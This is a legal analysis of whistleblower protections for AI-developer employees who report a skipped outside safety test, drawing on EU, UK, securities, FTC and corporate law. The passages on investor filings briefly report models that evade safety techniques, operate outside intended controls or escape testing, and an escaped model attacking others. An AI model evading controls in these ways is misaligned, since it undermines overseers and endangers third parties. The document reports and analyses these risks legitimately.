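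The Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security before August 2026. If the untested model exposed customers' personal data, for example, an employee could report a breach of data protection law. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. That argument is doubtful, since it would make Article 87 largely redundant, but it may help someone who reported before August 2026 or whose national law is out of date.

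The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose breaches whistleblowers may report, has a consumer rule that directly covers broken voluntary commitments. Under this rule, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has told them it follows. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy. A promise to have outsiders test every model is firm enough. If the developer advertised that it had signed an industry pledge containing that promise, the engineer might have a breach to report even if the AI Act did not apply. A promise that appears only in the developer's own framework fits less well, because the rule concerns codes that traders agree to be bound by.

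### Staff outside the EU

An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, and she may well have an infringement to report, because the Act binds American developers that sell models in Europe. But AIWI notes that EU law doesn't protect her from retaliation, so her protection has to come from American law. California's section 1102.5 covers violations of state and federal law, not European law. If the skipped test also broke the developer's SB 53 framework, she should report it as a violation of SB 53 too. It would be safer to send the report to California's Attorney General as well, because section 1102.5 does not specify whether "government agency" includes a foreign one.

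An employee's protection depends on the law that governs her employment, not on her citizenship. Koivula and Koch write that someone who works in the EU on a foreign contract is covered, and so is someone who works abroad on an EU contract. The first claim is fairly secure, because under EU rules on employment contracts, choosing California law cannot remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee normally works. The second is less certain, because a national whistleblower law may have territorial limits, so an engineer who moves from Dublin to San Francisco may no longer be protected under her old contract.

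Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, but British law also protects whistleblowers. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The obligation can arise under another country's law, so she could be protected if she told her manager about an infringement of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53. Reporting to the AI Office would be riskier, because British law sets stricter conditions for reports to bodies outside an official list of regulators.

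## Securities law: broken safety promises as false statements to investors

American securities law forbids a developer from misleading its investors, though it doesn't require the developer to keep its safety promises. If the developer in the hypothetical case told investors that an outsider tests every new model, the engineer who reports the skipped test may also be reporting securities fraud. Two federal laws protect employees who report such violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies with publicly registered securities and protects employees who report to a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

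### When a broken promise is fraud

The main prohibition is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. A company violates it by making a false or misleading statement that matters to investors, knowingly or recklessly, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it, but the SEC does not have to show either. The rule also applies to private companies because the shares they sell in a funding round are securities.

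As in fraud law generally, a broken promise is fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company committed securities fraud when it sold an option it secretly intended not to honor. If the developer's promise was sincere, the engineer needs to point to a false statement the developer made to investors after skipping the test.

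The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company violates Rule 10b-5 by leaving out a fact only if the omission makes something it did say misleading.

The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. When a fact's importance depends on something that may never happen, courts follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. One missed test at a company with billions in revenue therefore looks trivial if the model was harmless, but more important if the untested model could break into other companies' systems and lead to lawsuits.

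Intent can be hard to prove when the people who skipped the test are not the people who write to investors. A chief executive who signs a report without knowing what the launch team did may be neither dishonest nor reckless. But the SEC can punish some negligent misstatements made in selling securities. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, a company is liable to buyers for a material falsehood in its registration statement (the document it files to sell shares to the public), even if the falsehood was an honest mistake.

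### Slogans, forecasts and facts

Companies usually defend against such claims by arguing that no investor would have taken the statement literally. Hewlett-Packard won with this defense after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 for breaching its standards of conduct. Investors argued that the company's published ethics code had misled them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because such a code is "inherently aspirational" and sets out how people ought to behave without guaranteeing that they will.

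Courts and the SEC have taken specific safety claims more seriously. Before a 2010 explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited its low injury rate. A federal court let the investors' suit proceed, and the case settled for $265 million. The SEC alleged that Vale, a Brazilian mining company, had assured investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" on dam safety while hiding the poor condition of a dam whose 2019 collapse killed 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

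The closest precedent for a published AI safety framework is a case about computer security. SolarWinds, a software company, had described its security practices, such as its password rules, in a statement on its website. After hackers used its software to get into government agencies, the SEC sued the company. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including claims about vaguer assurances in press releases and blog posts, but kept a fraud claim based on the website statement (Cooley 2025). SolarWinds had written the statement largely for customers and posted it a year before the company went public, but investors could read it too.

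The ruling is of limited use. The court never ruled on SolarWinds's later argument that the SEC had conceded that the company carried out each policy in the statement. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, citing its discretion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*. The engineer would also be reporting a false statement before anything had gone wrong, whereas all three cases followed a disaster, which made it much easier to argue that the statements had mattered.

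On this pattern, "we are committed to responsible AI" is a slogan, while "an independent evaluator tests every model before our staff use it" is a claim somebody can check. Signatories to the White House Accord could make both kinds of statement. A signatory that tells investors it "supports" the Accord has said very little, but one that tells them in January 2027 that it has hired an outside auditor, when it hasn't, has made a false statement of fact.

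A developer may also argue that it was only describing its plans. A 1995 federal law that shields forecasts also covers plans for future operations, but it doesn't apply to initial public offerings, private companies or cases brought by the SEC. It also doesn't protect statements about what the company is already doing.

Warnings can also mislead if a company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' private data on its social network, but its parent company's next quarterly reports left the standard warnings about such risks unchanged. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue. A developer's warning that its staff "may not always follow" its testing policy is misleading in the same way if the developer knows they have already failed to follow it.

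### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. It protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or violations of any SEC rule or federal law on fraud against shareholders. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate.

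| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Companies with registered securities or SEC reporting duties | Any employer, public or private |
| Is a report to a manager enough? | Yes | No, the employee must first report to the SEC in writing |
| What the report may concern | Several kinds of fraud, and any SEC rule | Possible violations of federal securities law |

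Section 806 requires the employee's belief to be reasonable, and claims based on safety reports are weakest on this requirement. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a manager said his employer had fired him for reporting that fire-safety designs carried approval marks although nobody had reviewed them. A federal appeals court ruled against him because he could not reasonably have thought that this lapse defrauded shareholders. The facts closely resemble those of the skipped test.

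In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's review board was more generous to two employees of a clinical research company who had reported falsified records in a drug trial. The board held that an employee doesn't have to establish every element of fraud and can be protected for reporting a violation that is about to happen. An AI developer that markets itself to investors and customers on safety is more like Parexel, which sold reliable trial records, than like an engineering firm with one careless reviewer.

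Section 806 can also protect people who work for a listed company's contractors. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that a private contractor may not punish its own staff for reporting fraud at the public company it serves. If the outside evaluator fired an analyst for reporting that the developer had misled investors about the test, she might have a claim against the evaluator. Courts have held that section 806 does not apply to people who work outside the United States, so it probably does not help Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

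Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not require the employer to be publicly listed, but the Supreme Court limited it in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, said it had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC, as the act's definition of a whistleblower requires. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he had no claim under either law.

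An employee of a private company may lack protection from retaliation even if she reports to the SEC. Suppose she sends the SEC a tip and then complains to her manager, who doesn't know about the tip and fires her for complaining. Dodd-Frank protects an SEC whistleblower's internal complaints only if Sarbanes-Oxley or another law within the SEC's jurisdiction requires or protects them, and section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect them at a private company. The company could therefore argue that it fired her for an unprotected complaint. Her case is much clearer if the company knew about her SEC report.

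### Awards, and agreements that discourage reports

The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when original information they voluntarily provide leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. If an employee reports inside her company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the earlier date. This rule applies to the award and does not protect her from being fired before she goes to the SEC. Debevoise observed in March 2026 that awards had become smaller and that the SEC was bringing fewer cases.

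Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement's wording alone can violate the rule. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, over a form that threatened discipline for employees who discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced.

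Private companies must obey the rule too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up any SEC whistleblower award. The SEC still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) includes fines over employment agreements that discouraged whistleblowing.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

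This rule was the basis of the best-known whistleblower complaint about an AI developer. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements, and on July 1 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the agency's chair. In a summary of the letter, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the firm listed four faults:

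- non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC;
- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- staff had to waive compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process, according to heise online's *OpenAI*. This reply addressed only part of the complaint, since the waiver of awards and the consent requirement are separate terms.

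Senator Charles Grassley (2024) then asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI had changed the agreements, how often employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He also cited reports that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date it had set itself. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models before release.

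It isn't clear whether the complaint covered broken safety promises. Grassley wrote that it raised the agreements "among other allegations", which is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' account that it also accused OpenAI of defrauding investors. The law firm has kept the details confidential to protect its clients. Kohn said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since, and the visible result was a change to some of OpenAI's paperwork.

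The complaint does show an easier way for an employee of a private developer to reach the SEC. If the engineer's contract contains such a clause, she can report it along with the skipped test. She would then have reported a possible securities violation even if the SEC decided that no investor cared about the test.

### The SEC's cases about AI claims

The SEC has punished several companies for exaggerating their use of AI, mostly over claims about what their products could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had said its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed a human. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, alleging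 that he told investors AI was making purchases that contractors had completed by hand.

A claim about a test that never took place is false in much the same way, since the company told investors about a process that wasn't happening. But Nate's investors were paying for automation, so the claim clearly mattered to them. The SEC would have to explain why a missing safety test affects what a developer is worth. It does not appear to have brought a public case over a broken AI safety promise. Ten state attorneys general asked it in May 2026 to vet OpenAI's filings carefully, but they were worried about Altman's personal investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

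An employee can win a retaliation claim even if the SEC never acts on her report. But without earlier cases, she has no precedent to cite when the developer argues that she could not reasonably have believed the skipped test was securities fraud.

### Which developers have listed

Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have been public companies for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). So staff at five of the six companies that signed the White House Accord can now use section 806.

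OpenAI is the exception. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but said "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Altman has since tied the delay to safety decisions, and the company does not appear to have listed by early December. A confidential filing does not bring a company under section 806.

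Filing a registration statement publicly does not bring a company under section 806 until the statement takes effect. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on October 26, and the SEC declared it effective on November 18, according to Anthropic (2026). If Anthropic had fired an employee in early November for telling a manager about a misleading safety statement, she would probably have had no claim under section 806, but an employee fired for the same report in December could have one.

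Once a company is listed, employees also have more false statements to report, because a public company must publish quarterly and annual reports that its top executives certify. It must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella note. Section 806 covers violations of any SEC rule, so an employee could report a missed disclosure without alleging fraud. But the cybersecurity rule mainly concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, so it fits the theft of model weights better than an escaped model's attack on someone else.

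### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains many warnings about safety and, in the parts that commentators have discussed, few firm promises. On the cover, the company says its legal structure is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility", which a court would probably treat as a slogan rather than a firm promise.

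The risk warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that misaligned behavior in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Skipping a test would not make these warnings false, but the warnings would help an employee show that a skipped test was material, because Anthropic has told investors that an uncontrolled model on its own network could damage the business.

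*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives details of models that had already escaped testing. Investors would therefore struggle to argue that Anthropic made the common mistake of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred.

An employee who thinks the filing understates the danger is disagreeing with a forecast. Before the filing appeared, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that a prospectus turns talk about AI risk into a legal representation, and that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down "quite a lot". Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* ruling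 (2015), a sincere opinion misleads investors only if it contains a false fact or omits important facts about its basis. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its own people fear catastrophe.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other companies didn't, but would take its other proposed steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry did. An employee can't report a conditional promise as broken until the condition has been met.

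Anthropic's website may matter more than its prospectus. Its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. If Anthropic skipped one of those reviews and then stated on the hub that it was carrying them out, the statement would resemble the one SolarWinds posted. "Working towards" is safer wording because it can be true of a commitment the company hasn't yet met.

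### The skipped test at a private and a listed company

Suppose first that the developer is private. In a document for its last funding round, it told investors that an outsider tests every new model, and it is now using the same document to raise more money. The engineer tells her manager that no outsider tested the newest model, and the developer fires her. Neither federal law protects her, even if the developer is defrauding its new investors. Section 806 doesn't cover the company, and she hasn't told the SEC.

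If she had written to the SEC first and the developer had fired her for that, Dodd-Frank would probably protect her. The new funding round matters because the developer is now using a false statement to sell shares. In California she could also rely on section 1102.5, so the gap in federal law is most serious in states without a similar statute.

If the developer is listed, section 806 can protect the engineer's report to her manager, but much depends on the order of events. Suppose the developer skipped the outside test in May, then sold shares to the public in June with a prospectus that said every model underwent outside testing. The prospectus was false when investors bought, and the developer could be liable to them without proof of intent. The engineer would then have good reason to think she was reporting a securities violation.

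If the developer sold the shares in June and skipped the test in August, the prospectus was true when investors relied on it, and the developer generally has no duty to update it. The employee then needs to base her report on a later statement. A draft of the next quarterly report that repeats the claim about outside testing would be best, because under *Parexel* she may report a violation before it happens.

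Her wording matters in every version. If she writes only that the company broke its promise and someone might get hurt, the developer will argue, as AECOM did, that she raised a safety complaint unrelated to shareholders. She is better protected if she adds that the company tells investors it runs this test but did not run it, and that investors would care because an untested model has access to the company's code and customer data.

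## Consumer protection law: broken public promises as deception

A regulator can more easily challenge a false safety claim that misled customers than one that misled investors. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke voluntary promises. If the developer's sales material promises outside testing, the engineer who reports the skipped test may be reporting a violation of a federal statute. But the Act does not prohibit the developer from firing her for the report, so she needs protection under state law.

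### What counts as deception

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that a customer relied on the claim and lost money.

A sincere change of plan, which often defeats a fraud claim, is therefore a much weaker defense under consumer protection law. If a developer tells customers on its web page that "outside experts test every model," the statement becomes false on the day the developer skips a test, and it keeps misleading readers until someone changes it.

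Materiality is also easier to show because the FTC presumes that express claims, and claims that significantly involve health or safety, are material. The developer could try to rebut this presumption by arguing that people who use its current chatbot don't care about a newer model that only its staff can use.

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, whether or not the company made a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), a public interest law group made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The argument is harder to make about a skipped test than about an actual attack. The engineer can't say how likely the untested model is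 to hurt anyone, so she does better to report deception.

### How privacy promises became enforceable

In the 1990s no general federal law required American websites to have a privacy policy. Many posted one anyway, and the FTC treated the policies as claims to consumers. It brought its first such case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. The FTC alleged that the company had told members it would not share certain information without their permission and had then disclosed it to marketers.

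The FTC's case against Uber is the closest to the skipped test. In November 2014, after news reports that its employees had looked up riders' trips, Uber announced that it had a strict policy against such access and that its specialists continually monitored and audited access. The next month it built an automated monitoring system. According to the FTC, Uber stopped using the system less than a year later, and for more than nine months afterwards it rarely monitored employees' access.

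The FTC charged Uber with deception in August 2017 because its conduct did not match what it had told the public. The charge did not depend on proof that an employee had misused data. The FTC also challenged Uber's claims about how securely it stored data. Uber settled without a fine, but it had to set up a privacy program and have outsiders assess it every two years for twenty years. The FTC toughened the terms in 2018 after learning that Uber had concealed a data breach.

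Such a settlement turns a voluntary promise into a binding order, and violating the order can lead to large penalties. In 2011, Facebook settled a complaint that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019, it paid $5 billion to resolve claims that it had violated the resulting order.

These cases are good evidence of what the FTC considers deceptive, but weaker evidence of what a court would hold, because nearly all of them settled. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the FTC's claim that the Wyndham hotel group's privacy policy was deceptive, but Wyndham settled the next year, before any trial. The privacy promises also concerned customers' own data, which customers care about, while a promise about testing an internal model concerns them less directly.

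The FTC has also brought cases over AI claims. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. That case concerned a claim about quality. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a broken promise to test a frontier model for danger, but Merken and Scarcella write that its authority could extend to companies that conceal known security weaknesses or make inaccurate claims about their safeguards.

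### Borrowing protection from state law

In 2008 Congress banned retaliation against employees who report unsafe consumer products, and in 2010 it did the same for employees who report violations by consumer finance companies. The FTC Act has no such ban, and the FTC does not run a whistleblower award program like the SEC's.

Twitter fired Peiter Zatko, its head of security, in January 2022. That summer he told the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department that Twitter had broken a 2011 settlement with the FTC over its security practices. Twitter disputed his claims. If he had needed to sue for retaliation, he could have looked to securities law, since Twitter was then a listed company, or to California law, but the FTC Act would not have helped him.

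California's section 1102.5 fills this gap because it protects reports of violations of both federal and state statutes. An employee who tells her manager that the company's advertising is false can say she was reporting a violation of Section 5 and of the state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law. Section 1102.5 also protects testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry, so it would cover an employee who gave the FTC evidence that she reasonably believed revealed a violation.

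Together, Section 5 of the FTC Act and California Labor Code section 1102.5 cover some employees whom other laws miss. An OpenAI employee who complains only to her manager falls outside Sarbanes-Oxley, but section 1102.5 can protect her. Section 5 has no revenue or computing threshold, so it also applies to developers too small for SB 53's framework duty, which covers only the largest. An employee who gives the FTC secret test records in confidence also has a better claim to immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because she is reporting a suspected violation of law, not just a broken promise.

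The employee doesn't need to cite Section 5 in her report. But if she sues, she will have to identify a law she could reasonably have thought the company was breaking, and a broken promise alone is not enough.

Whether she is protected also depends on where she works. New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act both cover violations of federal law. In Texas the advertisement would still violate the federal statute, but she would probably have no claim if the developer fired her for reporting it.

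### Promises made to governments and rivals

Section 5 protects consumers, so it is harder to apply to a pledge made to the President or a competitor. The employee needs some reason to think that the promise reached customers and that they would take it as describing the company's conduct.

The FTC has enforced promises that companies first made to a government. Under a series of agreements between the United States and the EU, American companies could voluntarily certify to the Commerce Department that they would follow certain privacy principles. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies whose websites falsely claimed to be taking part. But unlike the White House Accord, these agreements required participants to declare their commitment publicly, partly so that the FTC could enforce it.

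A 2012 case against Google suggests that a company can also mislead the public by falsely claiming to follow rules it agreed on with its competitors. Google paid $22.5 million over what it had told users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and the FTC also alleged that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. The penalty was for breaking an earlier FTC order, so the case doesn't settle what Section 5 would require of a company under no order.

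Under these precedents, an employee would have a good basis for her report if the developer told customers that it complied with the Accord or an industry pledge and she knew that it didn't. If a sales team answers a hospital's safety questions by pointing to the Accord, the hospital's managers may well rely on it.

The engineer's position is less certain if the developer signed the pledge in public but never mentioned it in its marketing. She could argue that the companies signed before cameras to reassure the public, and that people who use their products saw the coverage. The developer would answer that it was discussing public policy with the government, not selling anything, and that the First Amendment protects such speech. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Kasky v. Nike*, but Nike had made its statements to defend its reputation with customers. A court could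 find the engineer's belief reasonable even if it would reject the deception claim, but she would be taking a real risk.

A confidential agreement between developers is the weakest basis for a deception claim. If a company promises its rivals that it will share news of vulnerabilities and then conceals one, the promise can't have misled consumers, because they never heard it. The company might still deceive customers if it hides the vulnerability from them while advertising the product as secure, and that would be the better thing for the employee to report.

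### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. But Walker reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would serve as a "moat" against smaller competitors.

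On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter most for broken promises, because investigators could compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what they did.

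Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays a CBS report that the FTC would also seek information from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. An evaluator could tell the FTC whether it had access to a particular model, which is the fact at issue in the skipped test.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

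An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations, but the agency declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers a broken safety commitment deceptive, or how it would treat employees who report one. It had announced no charges in the inquiry by early December. An employee can cite the inquiry as a sign that her concern is reasonable, but it does not establish that she is right.

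### Suits by state attorneys general

States have gone further than the FTC, using their own consumer protection laws. At least eight had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Many of their allegations concern harm to children, but they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

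The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, treats OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of a marketing campaign. The statement is close to a slogan, and a court may decide that no reasonable consumer would rely on it. Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim, so the case will not decide what Section 5 requires. But under Florida law, courts must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret that section, so a ruling would still be informative.

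Texas followed with its own lawsuit on October 23, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). If Texas won that order, OpenAI would be legally required to submit its models to outside review, whatever it had promised.

California's suit of November 16 is the most useful to the engineer because it concerns models that OpenAI had not released. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". If a court accepts this claim, developers will find it harder to argue that customers have no interest in what happens inside the company. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses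 OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state might therefore want to hear from employees who know which assurances were false, because they could supply what it says it has failed to get from the company.

### The skipped test in a sales brochure

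Suppose the developer tells business customers in a brochure that an independent evaluator tests every new model before the developer's own staff use it. The engineer tells her manager in San Francisco that the evaluator never had access to the newest model and that the brochure is now wrong. Section 1102.5 would probably protect her, because the brochure makes a specific safety claim to customers and she knows it is false. The claim is false even if the developer meant well and no one was harmed.

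The developer's best argument is that the claim was immaterial because no customer could use the model. The employee can answer that the developer must have thought customers cared, or it would not have put the claim in a brochure. Her answer is stronger if the model can access customers' files, because the missing test is then relevant to the safety of their data.

If the developer had removed the claim from its brochure and website before it skipped the test, she would have much less to report. She could still argue that the developer misled customers who had already signed up, if it knew they might still believe the claim and said nothing. If the developer removes the claim only after she complains, her report remains protected, because the claim was still misleading customers when she reported it.

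## Company charters and attorney-general conditions

Some AI developers have written a safety mission into their corporate charters, and OpenAI has also accepted conditions from two state attorneys general. A charter usually gives an employee less to report than a sales brochure does, though it may sound more binding, because its duties are loose and few people can enforce them. The conditions on OpenAI are more specific, and the attorneys general can go to court to enforce them.

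### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Such a corporation operates for profit, but its charter must name at least one public benefit to promote. Anthropic's charter names the goal of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that it benefits humanity in the long term.

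Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director satisfies the duty if her decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that hears about a missing test, discusses it and decides to go ahead has probably met that standard.

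Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that was $10 billion worth. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore reduced its threshold to $2 million, and some of its employees may now own enough to sue. But they would be suing as shareholders, and the statute does not protect their jobs.

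Nobody else can enforce the duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit, so a company's mission to benefit humanity does not give the public a legal claim. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more.

### Can an employee report neglect of the mission?

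A statute imposes the balancing duty, so the engineer could argue that a board that ignores the public benefit is violating state law. She could argue this in California as well as New York, because section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code doesn't specify that a state statute must be California's.

She would find it harder to show that she reasonably believed the directors had broken such a loose duty. The duty belongs to the board, and the launch team may have skipped the outside test without telling any director. She would need some sign that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or had made it without finding out what the test was for.

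Delaware courts also expect the directors of any corporation to make a good-faith effort to monitor its most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI developer might face a similar suit if they never hear about dangerous models. But this duty comes from judges' decisions, so reporting a breach of it fits section 1102.5 less well than reporting a violation of a statute.

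Delaware corporate law governs these directors wherever the company operates, but incorporating there doesn't extend the protection of Delaware employment law to all the company's employees. An engineer in San Francisco still depends on California employment law.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It later planned to remove its for-profit business from the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. OpenAI then changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists those Jennings obtained.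 Bonta's are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed.

The two officials had this leverage because state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people the charities are supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". These beneficiaries have no claim under the public benefit statute, but an attorney general can act for them under charity law.

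| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' decisions on safety and security | May consider only the mission | The same, through a clause in the company's charter |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt a release | The same, plus a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions |
| Notice to the attorney general | Before significant changes in corporate governance | Before material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a new mission |
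| Monitoring | None in the published list | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter and with nonprofit directors twice a year |
| Disputes | The attorney general may go to court | San Francisco Superior Court |

OpenAI's directors ordinarily have a duty to balance profit against the mission, but the first condition bars them from considering profit on safety and security issues. A director who votes to drop a safeguard because a rival is about to launch would therefore break a fairly clear rule.

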